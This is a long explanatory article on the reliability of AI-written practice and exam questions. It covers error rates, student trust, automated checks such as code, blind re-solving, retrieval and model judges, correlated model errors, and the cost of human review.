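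Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform company, ran a trial in five British secondary schools. Students who got a question wrong chatted with a human tutor, chatted with a language model supervised by a human, or read a pre-written hint. Students did about equally well with the model and the human tutor, and worst with the hint. Only 0.14% of the model's messages contained an error. The supervisors corrected these before students saw them, so the trial did not show how the errors would have affected students.

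Christodoulou estimates that a student who exchanged 50 messages per lesson, in five lessons a week for 35 weeks, would encounter about 12 errors a year. She expects this to be enough to make students doubt the tutor even when it is right.

Students who reacted like that would be making a mistake. Suppose 0.14% of the keys in a practice app were wrong. When a student who answers 95% of questions correctly disagreed with a key, the key would be wrong only about 3% of the time. But the forecasting experiments suggest that people do abandon good systems over a few errors, so Christodoulou's prediction seems plausible.

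The comparison with textbooks is harder to assess, because the post gives no measured error rate for them. Human-written exams can contain wrong keys, such as the two in a set of 25 statistics questions. Textbook errors are easier to catch and correct, though, because thousands of students and teachers use the same page for years and the publisher can fix it in the next edition. A question that a model writes for one student doesn't get this repeated use and correction.

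Christodoulou also points out that when a teacher makes a mistake in class, two or three puzzled students usually raise their hands. A student alone with an app can't see whether classmates are confused too. If the student who gets 379.5 metres in the physics problem knew that everyone else had got the same answer, they might suspect that the question was wrong.

### Alpha School

Alpha School, an American chain, kept growing after 404 Media reported on its faulty lessons in early 2026. In a denial that WBUR published, the company defended its platform, privacy practices and approach to AI tools in general terms, but gave no figure for faulty lessons or questions. Anna Davlantes, a spokesperson, later told Scientific American that the chain's learning scientists spend their days "poking holes in everything constantly" to improve it.

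Alpha's school chain has kept expanding, which is some evidence against the idea that errors destroy trust. Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day*, cites a count of about 1,500 students on roughly 50 campuses and reports that more than 2,600 public-school students in Texas and South Carolina also use Alpha's software. Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, found that many parents understood that the school's marketing exaggerated how fast children learned and loved the school anyway. Piper attributes its appeal partly to its place in debates about the purpose of education and partly to the ambitious, well-off classmates it offers.

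Enrolment is a poor measure of whether students trust the questions, though. Parents choose the school, and Alpha offers students prizes for doing well on tests, so a child may work through the questions without trusting them much. According to Scientific American, the adults who supervise students at Alpha generally aren't trained teachers, so a child who disagrees with an answer key may have nobody nearby who can tell whether the key is right.

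It is also unclear how many of Alpha's questions a language model wrote. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, a parent's account of the school, described the children's platform as having no generative AI and being closer to a very good checklist that schedules revision. 404 Media's report described AI-generated lessons. The two accounts may concern different parts of the platform or different times. Arshad also reports that only 42% of Alpha's students met its goal of learning twice as fast in both mathematics and reading, but nobody has shown that faulty questions contributed to this.

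### How much distrust is useful

The chatbot study by Li and colleagues suggests that some distrust helps students notice errors. But a student who rejects every answer key they disagree with would be far worse off than one who accepts every key. If 2% of keys are wrong and a student answers 80% of questions correctly, accepting every key will mislead the student on two questions in 100, while rejecting the key after every disagreement will leave nearly 20 real mistakes uncorrected.

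A student should believe their own answer over the key only if, when the two disagree, the student is more likely than not to be right. If 2% of keys are wrong, the student has to be about as reliable as the key, or right about 98% of the time. Few students are that reliable across a whole exam syllabus, but many are on a particular question, such as one they have solved twice by different methods.

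When a student's answer disagrees with the key, the sensible response is to rework the problem and look for a mistake. If the student gets the same answer again and can't find anything wrong, they have good reason to suspect the key and can check with a textbook or a teacher. This takes less time than checking every answer, and it directs effort to the questions where the student or the key must be wrong. It won't catch a wrong key that the student agrees with, and it is hardest for struggling students, who have many disagreements to check and few ways to check them.

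### Telling students who wrote the questions

Schools and companies have to decide whether to tell students that AI wrote their questions, and the effect of telling them is unclear. Experiments by Logg and colleagues suggest that the label could make students rely more on an answer, while research on algorithm aversion suggests that it could make them less forgiving of errors. Disclosing it afterwards can cause anger, as it did when the State Bar of California revealed in 2025 that AI had helped to write some questions on its licensing exam.

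Dang and Nguyen's 2026 study tested a more informative label, "AI-generated and academically verified". In a first-year economics course at a British university, a lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which generates material from uploaded documents, to make podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides with quizzes. A teaching assistant checked everything against the course documents before students received it with the label.

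The researchers collected comments from 36 students after the exam. Several had expected mistakes because chatbots had given them wrong answers before, and the label reassured them. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA", meaning the graduate teaching assistant, whom the students knew from tutorials. Another said the label made him more critical, because he stopped asking whether the material was right and began asking deeper questions about it. The quotations come from an assistant's notes, and students who liked the material may have been more willing to talk. Still, the comments suggest that students trusted a person they knew, so a label with an unfamiliar name, or no name, might reassure them less.

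Exam results fit the idea that checking helps weaker students most. Only the second half of the course had the new material. The share of students scoring below 60% in that half fell from the previous year by 24.7 percentage points relative to the change in the first half. Part of that difference came from worse marks in the first half, and students may have moved revision time to the half with more resources. No group received the same material without the checking or without the label, so the study can't separate the effect of either from the effect of extra material.

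A "verified" label can also mislead. If a school adds new material faster than its staff can check it, or changes to another model that makes different mistakes, the label may stay on the page after the checking has become superficial. Students who have learned to trust the label would then be less likely to notice errors than if they had seen no label. Dang and Nguyen recommend that schools record who checked what, and when.

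## Checking questions by machine before students see them

Staff can check only a limited number of questions, so developers first use software to remove many of the faulty ones. A program can compute the answer, a model can solve the question again without seeing the key, software can compare the facts with a course text, and a model can judge the question as a whole. It makes sense to run the checks in that order because a calculation needs almost no computing power and gives the same result every time, while a model's overall judgment is the least reliable.

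### Computing the answer with code

For the physics problem whose key was 561 metres, a program with the distance formula gets 379.5 metres and rejects the question because the answers don't match. The program should also compare the options with each other, because a question with a correct key can still have a second correct option. A few lines of code could have found the two equivalent options in the Vietnamese question about a plane.

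This check works only if its formula is right. If a person wrote and tested the formula, as with a template, the check will catch a dropped ½ in the answer key. If the model that wrote the question also writes the program, it may leave out the ½ in both places, and the program will then confirm the wrong answer of 561 metres. The check also doesn't catch false statements in the question, such as GPT-5.2's hint about the normal force in the loop-the-loop problem.

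Programming questions suit this check well, because software can run the code in the question and see what it prints. Duan, Nwanganga and Wang (2026), in *CODE-GEN*, describe a system that does this for introductory Python. GPT-4.1 writes each question from the instructor's own materials, with a calculator for the arithmetic. GPT-5-mini then checks the question and can run its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code does no damage. Six people with long experience of teaching programming reviewed 288 questions together with the checker's verdicts. Their judgements of the answer keys work out as follows:

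| | Experts found the key right | Experts found the key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepted the key | 265 | 4 |
| Checker rejected the key | 11 | 8 |

The checker caught eight of the 12 wrong keys, which cut the share of wrong keys from 4.2% of all questions to 1.5% of those it accepted. The true number of missed errors may be higher, because the experts saw the checker's verdict and reasons before giving their own, and only one expert reviewed each question.

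In one of the 11 false alarms, the correct answer was the number 2, which was the first option. The checker worked out 2 correctly, but then took the second option to be the marked answer and rejected the question. In other cases, the checker approved a question in its written analysis but rejected it in its final verdict. Ordinary code could prevent the first kind of mistake by comparing the computed value with the text of the marked option.

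### Solving the question again without the key

Many questions can't be checked by computing a formula or running code. For these, software can remove the answer key and the explanation, shuffle the options, and send the rest to a model, which writes out its working and answers. The software repeats this several times and compares the most common answer with the key. If they match, the question goes on to the next check; otherwise, the developer discards the question or sends it to a person.

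Hiding the answer key from the checking model matters because a model that sees an answer may alter its working to reach it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) gives an example. In one problem, James turned 27 three years ago, and in five years Matt will be twice James's age, so Matt is now 65. A student reversed the relation and wrote 2(x + 5) = 35, where x is Matt's age. The researchers gave the student's work and the correct solution to Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained for mathematics, and asked it to correct the work. It kept the student's mistake, reached x = 30, and two lines later stated without justification that x = 65. The model could solve the problem correctly when given only the question. A checker that sees a wrong key could produce similar false working and approve the key.

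Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps when the model is usually right, because its answers vary. If it is right 80% of the time on a question and its attempts are independent, the majority of five attempts is right 94% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting therefore makes a model less reliable on questions it usually gets wrong.

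An early test on school mathematics found both large gains and a limit. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, had ChatGPT solve each problem ten times and kept the most common answer. The Hechinger Report gives these error rates:

| Subject | Before voting | Most common of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
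| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

These rates are out of date, since current models rarely fail at school algebra. The statistics row still matters because almost half of the errors remained after ten attempts, which suggests that ChatGPT was repeating the same mistakes. Pardos and Bhandari then removed the wrong solutions and used the rest as hints in a trial with 274 adults. Learners given ChatGPT's hints improved significantly more than learners given no hints, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of learners given hints written by human tutors. Model-written material can therefore be useful once someone has removed the errors.

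Checking how many attempts agree can also help catch wrong answers. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), researchers had three open models solve grade-school word problems, with four attempts per problem. The majority answer was wrong in about 3% of 1,170 cases, but in the 1,082 cases where all four attempts agreed, it was wrong once. A developer who accepts only unanimous answers would discard 7.5% of such questions and avoid nearly all the mistakes.

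Requiring unanimous answers loses more questions on harder material. *SAND-Math* (2025) describes a system that writes difficult mathematics questions without answer keys, has a model solve each several times, and keeps a question only if every answer is the same. It kept 17,578 of 23,437 questions, discarding about a quarter. Some of the discarded questions were probably unsolvable or ambiguous, but others may have been sound questions that the solver sometimes got wrong, and these are likely to be among the hardest in the set.

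A stronger model can settle the disputed cases. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 leading models wrote 570 mathematics problems and solved each other's. Whenever a solver's answer differed from the answer from the model that wrote the problem, GPT-5.4 read all the proposed answers and their working, decided whether the problem had a single well-defined solution, and chose the answer it judged correct. It excluded 11 problems. When Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated this step on 414 problems, the two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time and chose different answers on only two problems. A check by hand found that each model had been wrong once. Both errors were corrected when the researchers ran each model twice more and used its most common answer.

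Re-solving misses some errors, though. A model that has to pick a letter will pick one even if the question has no valid answer, such as one that asks for the area of a triangle but gives only two sides and no angle. The instructions should therefore let it answer "none of these" or "more than one". Re-solving also checks only the answer key, so the Nineteenth Amendment question would pass even though its explanation gives the wrong year for ratification.

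### Comparing facts with the course text

Software can find that wrong year by splitting the stem and explanation into separate claims, searching the textbook or the teacher's notes for the passage closest to each, and having a model decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The question fails this check because the explanation dates ratification to 1919 and the textbook dates it to 1920.

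The software has to check the answer key as a separate claim, just as it checks the explanation. In the question that wrongly gives Hamilton as the author of *Federalist* No. 10, a textbook would confirm what the explanation says about how many of the essays he wrote. The software will reject the question only if it also looks up "Hamilton wrote *Federalist* No. 10".

Course texts also help catch questions that break a class's conventions, such as one in a general computing quiz that accepts only Python's "elif". Duan and colleagues use the instructor's materials earlier, when the model writes the question. Their experts agreed that 98.6% of the questions tested the intended concept, the best result among the seven criteria.

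The weak point is the model that decides whether a passage supports a claim. In *A²Search* (2025), which is about questions with several valid answers, researchers gave four models 208,829 candidate answers with the evidence retrieved for each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 8.5% of them supported, and o4-mini called 20.8% supported. The researchers then compared the verdicts with human judgements:

| Models that had to call an answer supported | Answers kept | Humans agreed |
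|---|---|---|
| At least one of four | 27.3% | 64% |
| At least two | 17.3% | 79% |
| At least three | 9.4% | 96% |
| All four | 4.6% | 99% |

If the human checks are representative, about 36,000 of the answers that at least one model accepted had real support. Requiring all four models to agree kept about 9,600 of these, or roughly a quarter, and requiring three kept about half. For practice questions, this loss is acceptable if the generator can easily write replacements.

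As with the H₃ test, claims that the course text doesn't cover are a problem, and developers who accept them all let false details through. The software may also retrieve the wrong passage, and the text itself may be out of date.

### Asking a model to judge the whole question

Calculating or looking up the answer won't catch some faults, such as a vague stem, a missing figure, or an explanation that supports an option other than the key. To find these, developers give a model the whole question with its key and explanation, describe what counts as a fault, and ask whether the question has one. Isley and colleagues used o3-mini this way to filter their college exams.

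Geisler and Kortemeyer tested how closely language models' verdicts on practice problems match an expert's. At ETH Zurich, 34 students in an introductory physics course spent 90 minutes preparing for an exam with a chatbot that wrote problems on request, usually two at a time for the student to choose between. It wrote 543 problems, some multiple-choice and some with a numerical answer. Kortemeyer, who has taught introductory physics for more than two decades, spent several days solving them all and assigning about 10,000 labels. Three cheaper OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini at its lowest reasoning setting) then judged the same problems by the same criteria.

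The researchers scored the judges with F1, a measure that combines two things: how many of the problems a judge gives a label deserve it, and how many of the problems that deserve the label get it. They calculated F1 for each label and took the average, so a judge can't do well by calling every problem sound when most of them are. They counted a check as reliable if its F1 was at least 0.80. The table gives the best of the three models for the checks that matter most here:

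| Check | Best judge | F1 | Same verdict as the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem includes a hint about the method | o3-mini | 0.84 | 85% |
| The problem states the unit of the answer | GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 90% |
| The answer is correct | o3-mini | 0.83 | 86% |
| The problem is solvable | o3-mini | 0.61 | 91% |
| The wording is clear | GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 94% |
| All necessary information is there | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 80% |
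| Exactly one option is correct | o3-mini | 0.57 | 76% |
| The numerical problem has exactly one solution | o3-mini | 0.47 | 89% |

Only the top three checks reached the threshold with enough examples of both labels to trust the result. The judges were much worse at recognising impossible, incomplete and ambiguous problems, although the raw agreement looks high. This is clearest in the bottom row, where a judge that approved every numerical problem would get exactly the same scores. The best judge therefore apparently found none of the roughly 11% of numerical problems that allowed more than one solution.

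Higher reasoning settings for o3-mini did not improve its verdicts on whether answers were correct. Geisler and Kortemeyer suggest having a newer reasoning model solve each problem and compare its answer with the stored one, since models such as GPT-5 Thinking solve about 90% of typical introductory physics problems. This blind re-solving would probably work better than any of the three judges did.

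The researchers' own shortlist checks whether the answer is correct, whether the problem is complete, whether it states the unit, and whether it includes a hint about the method. They chose these partly because the checks correlated with students' preferences. However, students picked a problem before trying to solve it, so their choice reflects how it looked. The shortlist suits a chatbot that has to offer attractive problems quickly, but a team that publishes multiple-choice questions also needs to check that exactly one option is correct. After the session, about three-quarters of the students rated the generator useful or rather useful, and some of the critical comments mentioned wrong answer keys.

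The evidence above rests on only one expert's labels and on models from early 2025, and current judges are probably better. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* (Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal, 2026) compared newer models with three experts in medical education on 85 exam questions written by faculty, and the models differed widely. The experts found at least one writing flaw in 50 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 43 of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 44, but each also flagged 12 of the 35 questions that the experts considered flawless. Llama 3.3 70B flagged only five of the 50.

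Claude and Gemini agreed closely with the experts on negatively worded stems (a kappa of 0.90) and fairly well on inconsistent numbers (0.66), but barely agreed with them on whether the correct option stood out. The experts also disagreed with each other about much of this. All three experts gave the same rating for how well a question matched its learning objective in only one case out of 85. On matters of taste, a model's low score may therefore reflect the experts as much as the model. The study's list of flaws did not include an incorrect answer key.

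### Whether models can find a mistake in working

A judge that reads an explanation has to notice where it goes wrong, which is a different skill from solving the problem. Srivatsa and colleagues asked models to find the first wrong step in 1,002 wrong student solutions to grade-school word problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder problems. Guessing a step at random would have succeeded 18% of the time on the easier set and 10% on the harder one.

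| GPT-4o was given | Grade-school problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| The problem and the student's solution | 54% | 39% |
| The same, plus a correct solution | 64% | 44% |
| The same, plus a corrected version of the student's own solution | 65% | 49% |

Even with a correct solution to compare, GPT-4o missed the first wrong step in more than a third of the easier cases. Whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it found the mistake in someone else's solution. The models had an advantage over a question checker because they were told that each solution contained a mistake. On the other hand, a checker only has to notice that something is wrong, not locate the step. The models are also out of date, and newer ones surely score higher.

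*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* describes a checking model that approved a wrong solution to a problem that could easily be a practice question. Sara earns $4 for each time she mows a lawn after the first four times, but the solution counted every mowing. The checking model copied out the condition about the first four mowings word for word, then marked the wrong formula as matching it. A model can therefore write a review that looks careful and includes the detail that should have made it reject the answer.

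Splitting the judge's task into small steps with definite answers may help. A judge asked "Is this explanation correct?" can reply with a general impression. If it is asked how much Sara earns for five mowings, the one correct answer is $4, and ordinary code can compare that with the $20 that the wrong formula gives.

### Rewriting until the judge finds nothing

A system can send the judge's criticism of a rejected question back to the writer instead of discarding the question. Wang and Katsaggelos built their system around this loop. A *generator* writes the stem, options, key and explanation. A *detector* checks the question for the four error types, scores it, and reports what it found. The generator revises the question, and a detector checks the new version. Each detector also chooses which type of error to check next, based on which errors tend to occur together.

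The loop ends when either of two conditions holds. Here H(t) is the error score after round t, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small numbers that the developer sets:

H(t) < ε₁, or |H(t) − H(t−1)| < ε₂

Suppose the four error types have equal weights and the detector checks the question about price changes, whose key is $80 instead of $75. It finds a mathematical error, so H is 0.25. If the generator changes the key to $75 and corrects the explanation, H falls to 0, below ε₁, and the loop ends with a sound question.

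If the generator only rewords the explanation and repeats the mistake, H stays at 0.25. The change from the previous round is zero, below ε₂, so the loop ends with the wrong key still in place. The same happens if a revision removes one error and introduces another of equal weight. The limit on small changes saves money, but a question that stops the loop this way should go to a human reviewer or be discarded. Wang and Katsaggelos do not describe this step.

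They report that errors in a sample of AP-style science and mathematics questions fell by about 50% after one round and by more than 90% after seven. They do not give the sample size or the initial error rate, or say who or what judged the final questions. If the detector did, the figures measure how well the generator learned to pass the detector's checks, and they leave out any error the detector misses. Wang's commercial interest is another reason to want an independent test.

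Judging by the figures, some errors seem hard to remove by revision. If every round halved the errors, less than 1% would remain after seven rounds. If closer to 10% remained, each round after the first removed only about a quarter of the errors still left.

Wang and Katsaggelos argue that the detector makes fewer mistakes than the generator because it assesses a finished question, while the generator needs some randomness to produce varied ones. They did not measure this. The ETH judges also assessed finished problems but missed many that were unsolvable or incomplete.

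The savings are also smaller than the difference in token prices. Seven rounds need about 15 requests, one for the draft and two in each round for a check and a revision. GPT-4.1-nano costs one-eleventh as much per token as o3-mini, so at equal length the full loop would cost more than a single draft by o3-mini. The loop compares better when reasoning models write long working, which raises their cost, and when questions leave the loop early, as many do. Still, a developer should compare the loop with a better model that writes the question once and then solves it without seeing the answer key.

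### What a filter lets through

The value of a check depends on how many faulty questions it catches and how many sound ones it rejects. Suppose 10% of 1,000 generated questions are faulty, and a check catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. It removes 80 of the 100 faulty questions and 90 of the 900 sound ones. That leaves 830 questions, 20 of them faulty, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4% and 17% of the questions are discarded.

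In general, if p is the share of faulty questions, c the share of those that the check catches, and r the share of sound questions that it rejects:

error rate after the check = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

The same check does different work on better or worse material:

| Faulty before the check | Faulty after it | Discarded | Share of discarded questions that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
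| 20% | 5.3% | 24% | 33% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 17% | 53% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 11% | 86% |

As models improve, most of the questions a filter rejects are good. Losing them matters little if a model can write replacements in seconds, but it can make the question bank too easy for exam practice, because a solver that fails mostly on hard questions will reject mostly hard questions. Developers should therefore compare the difficulty of the questions before and after filtering.

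An error rate of 2.4% also means that a student who answers 50 questions has about a 70% chance of meeting at least one faulty one. If a second check also catches 80% of the faulty questions, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it would remove 16 of the remaining 20 and cut the error rate to about 0.5%. Together, the two checks would discard 27% of the questions.

If the second check misses the same 20 faulty questions, the error rate rises from 2.4% to 2.7%, because the check still rejects 10% of the sound questions, leaving 729.

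### Mistakes that the checkers share

Real checks fall between these two extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

If two checkers each miss 20% of faulty questions, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With no correlation, four of every 100 faulty questions get past both. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open models on true and false statements, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity as well as from its text. In one of the tests that used internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models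 from different families. At those values, about ten and eight of every 100 faulty questions, respectively, would get past both checkers.

Choosing a checker from another developer therefore helps less than one might expect. In the same test, two models from the same family both accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. In another version of the test, using different families had no advantage. Because both checkers' miss rates enter the formula directly, a more accurate checker usually helps more than a less similar one.

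Errors are most strongly correlated when the same model answers repeatedly. In the benchmark by Deutsch and Oca, GPT-5.1 was right in at least 98 of 100 trials on 14 of the 20 mechanics questions. It got three others wrong every time, and on two of those it chose the same wrong option in all 100 trials. If GPT-5.1 had written one of those two questions and marked its wrong answer as correct, all 100 blind solutions by the same model would have matched the key, and a vote among them would not have revealed the error.

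The benchmark made the task harder than a good check would, since GPT-5.1 saw screenshots and could answer only with a letter. It would probably have answered more questions correctly if it could have written out its working. The questions come from two standard tests of physics concepts, one on mechanics and one on electricity and magnetism, and their wrong options often match common misunderstandings. Good practice questions have such options too, so they are a likely place for a model to make the same mistake each time.

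On difficult questions, a model's agreement with itself can be almost useless as a sign that its answer is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers, in batches of 50 per question, to competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. On 77% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step first, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Part of the agreement came from the position of the options, so a re-solving check should shuffle them between attempts. AP questions are easier than these, and difficulty matters a great deal, since unanimous answers to grade-school problems were almost always correct.

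Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared mistakes are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

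Larger panels have the same limit. The nine model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on a mathematics benchmark, and all of them missed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 8%), so no vote among them could have recovered the correct answers to those problems.

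Some of those 17 problems may have had wrong reference answers. That would be good news for anyone checking keys, because it would mean that disagreement from every model is a reason to suspect the key. The dangerous case is when the writer and all the checkers make the same mistake, because the check then shows no disagreement.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to catch some of these mistakes without human labels. They present a claim and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. For a practice question, a developer could ask in separate requests whether the keyed option is correct and whether it is incorrect. But the test misses cases where a model confidently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and most mistakes by models trained to answer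 consistently are of this kind.

A check that does not rely on a model's knowledge will not repeat the model's mistakes. A program with a tested formula returns 379.5 metres no matter how many models answer 561, and a textbook gives 1920 as the year the Nineteenth Amendment was ratified even if the question's explanation gives another year. A conceptual physics question about a diagram usually has no formula to run or passage to look up, so if the models agree on a wrong answer, only a person who knows the physics is likely to catch it.

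## Human review and the cost of producing questions at scale

People who know the subject can catch many of the faults that machine checks miss, but their time costs far more than running the model. The cost of a reviewed question therefore depends mainly on how long each review takes and how many drafts the reviewers throw away.

### What a sound review involves

A reviewer should know the subject and preferably the course, and should solve the question before looking at the key. A second person should do the same separately. A small group of students should then try the question before it counts towards anyone's score. Makers of high-stakes exams go much further, using a process that *Limitations of large language model-generated multiple-choice questions in ophthalmology* describes as intentionally slow, with repeated expert review.

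The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit, writes multiple-choice questions for the exams that license American lawyers. Developing them may take up to three years, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026). Committees of legal experts check that each question suits the exam. Two independent specialists in each of the seven subjects then check the questions for bias and legal accuracy. The NCBE then includes new questions, unscored, on a real exam. It scores a question on a later exam only if the people who got it right also tended to do well overall.

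A practice app doesn't need three years per question, but it does benefit from a second reviewer. Apart from catching more faults, two people who work separately give the team an estimate of how many faults both have missed. Suppose they check the same 500 questions. One finds 20 faulty questions, the other finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. If the first finds n₁, the second finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is:

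total faulty questions ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one reviewer finds 20 faulty questions, another finds 18, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 12 = 30. Together the reviewers have found 26, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the reviewers don't influence each other. Subtle faults are hard for everyone to find, so the true number left is probably higher. The method also fails if both reviewers look at the answer key first, as did the two educators who passed the Vietnamese question with two equivalent answers.

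The Learning Agency's *The Universal Math Exam Pilot* describes a review closer in scale to that of a practice product. The agency, an American education research company, had DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet write 800 SAT-style questions. Staff removed 53 for cultural bias and 36 because they needed a figure. Teachers who had attended a training session rated the other 711 on a three-point scale, and a specialist in SAT questions settled 146 doubtful cases. The team chose 46 questions for an exam that 146 students took in the spring of 2025.

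After the exam, the team flagged 16 of the 46 questions because they were too easy or too hard, or because students' answers did not fit the statistical model. On at least one question, students with higher scores did slightly worse than students with lower scores. None of this proves an answer key was wrong, and the students were mostly high achievers, which made the questions look easier than they would in an ordinary class. But teachers had already approved the questions, so the team would not have known about these problems without the trial run.

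The ratings were also a weak check for errors. Teachers scored overall quality, topic, vocabulary and answer choices, but gave no separate score for whether the answer key was correct. The agency reports that more than half of the nearly 300 questions with two ratings got the top score from at least one teacher. This measure is generous because it counts a question even if the other teacher gave it the lowest score.

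### Fifteen drafts for five questions

*Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions*, by An, Acharya and colleagues, describes how lecturers at Drexel University in Philadelphia reviewed AI-written questions for their own classes, two undergraduate data-science courses in spring 2025. The lecturers divided each two-hour lecture into segments of 10 to 15 minutes and ended each segment with five multiple-choice questions, which mostly came from free versions of Google's Gemini models working from the lecture notes. About two-thirds of the generated questions did not meet the lecturers' standards, so they typically had to request at least 15 to get five good ones.

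They list twelve kinds of defect, and at least five of them can mislead students or mark them wrongly:

- **Mistakes.** One question asked for part of a table of numbers in Python, and none of its four options was correct.
- **Hallucinations.** Another was about an attribute called "arr.rank", which the lectures never mentioned and the model had made up.
- **Ambiguous answers.** A question about the cost function for logistic regression, a common statistical method, offered both "log likelihood" and "cross-entropy", and either is defensible.
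- **False assumptions.** The model treated a suggested order of steps as the only correct one.
- **Ambiguous questions.** One asked what data structure usually contains "the features" without making clear whether it meant their names or the data.

The other seven defects are mostly weak writing: a hint in the stem, duplicated options, easy distractors, trivial facts, a correct option much longer than the rest, negations in every distractor, and two ideas joined in one question. The example of joined ideas begins with overfitting, when a model follows its training data too closely, and then asks how to fix underfitting, the opposite problem. It also has a more serious problem, because two of its options, loosening the limits on the model's complexity and adding more features, are standard remedies for underfitting.

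An and colleagues do not count how often each defect occurred, so the two-thirds figure is a rejection rate. The share of faulty questions must have been lower. Newer models would probably produce fewer wrong answers, but a lecturer might still reject many drafts as trivial or too easy.

In the week after lectures with practice questions, students who used the questions averaged 89% on a quiz about the material (31 scores). Two weeks later, after lectures without practice questions, the average was 73% (27 scores). The researchers did not assign students at random, and the two quizzes covered different topics, so a harder second topic could explain some of the gap.

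The study also compared practice with no practice. It supports giving students questions that a lecturer has checked, but it can't show how well unchecked questions would have worked. An and colleagues conclude that instructors still have to verify and revise the questions before students see them.

The study did not measure how long the checking took, but it could be a lot of work. A two-hour lecture has eight to twelve segments, which need 40 to 60 good questions and therefore 120 to 180 drafts. At three minutes per draft, a lecturer would spend six to nine hours checking questions for one lecture.

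### What a usable question costs

The average cost of a question that passes review is:

cost per usable question = (g + r) / a

Here g is the cost of generating one draft, r is the cost of reviewing it, and a is the share of drafts that reviewers accept. Suppose a reviewer earns $40 an hour, spends three minutes on each draft, and accepts one draft in three. Then r is $2, and each usable question requires an average of three reviews, which cost $6 in total.

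Generation barely affects the total. At the $1.10 per million tokens that Wang and Katsaggelos list for o3-mini, a draft that uses 10,000 tokens, including the model's working, costs about one cent. Cheaper models therefore make drafts cheaper without making reviewed questions noticeably cheaper. Review time and the share accepted matter much more:

| Review time per draft | One in three accepted | Two in three accepted | Nine in ten accepted |
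|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.74 |
| 3 minutes | $6.00 | $3.00 | $2.22 |
| 10 minutes | $20.00 | $10.00 | $7.41 |

Three minutes per question is an assumption, and probably a tight one for mathematics or physics. In the longest version of the Learning Agency's exam, students had 105 minutes for 40 questions, or about 2.6 minutes each. A reviewer has to solve the question and also read the answer key, the options and the explanation. A multi-part problem such as GPT-5.2's loop-the-loop question would take much longer.

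Reviewers can reject an obviously weak draft quickly. If each rejection takes 30 seconds and each acceptance three minutes, a usable question takes four minutes of work and costs $2.67. Quick rejection saves less time when the drafts are well written but have wrong answer keys, because a reviewer usually has to solve the question to find the error.

A better model or an automatic filter raises the share of drafts that reviewers accept. But even if every draft were sound, a reviewer would have to spend three minutes checking each one, so each question would still cost at least $2.

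Having a second reviewer check only the drafts that the first accepted raises the cost per usable question from $6 to $8, while having both review every draft doubles it to $12. Both figures assume that the second reviewer agrees with the first, and each extra rejection raises the cost. The cheaper arrangement cannot be used to estimate how many faults both reviewers missed, so a team could have both check a random few hundred drafts and use the cheaper arrangement for the rest.

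Whether AI drafts save a teacher time depends on how quickly the teacher writes questions without them. If a teacher accepts one draft in three, each usable question takes nine minutes of review, so a teacher who can write and check a good question in eight minutes saves no time. Many teachers take longer and probably do save time, provided they really review the drafts.

Review labour grows with the size of the question bank. A bank of 1,000 usable questions requires 3,000 reviews, which take 150 hours and cost $6,000. A bank of 100,000 requires 300,000 reviews, which take 15,000 hours, or more than seven people working full time for a year. A company can generate 300,000 drafts far faster than people can review them, and it saves most of the cost if it releases them without review.

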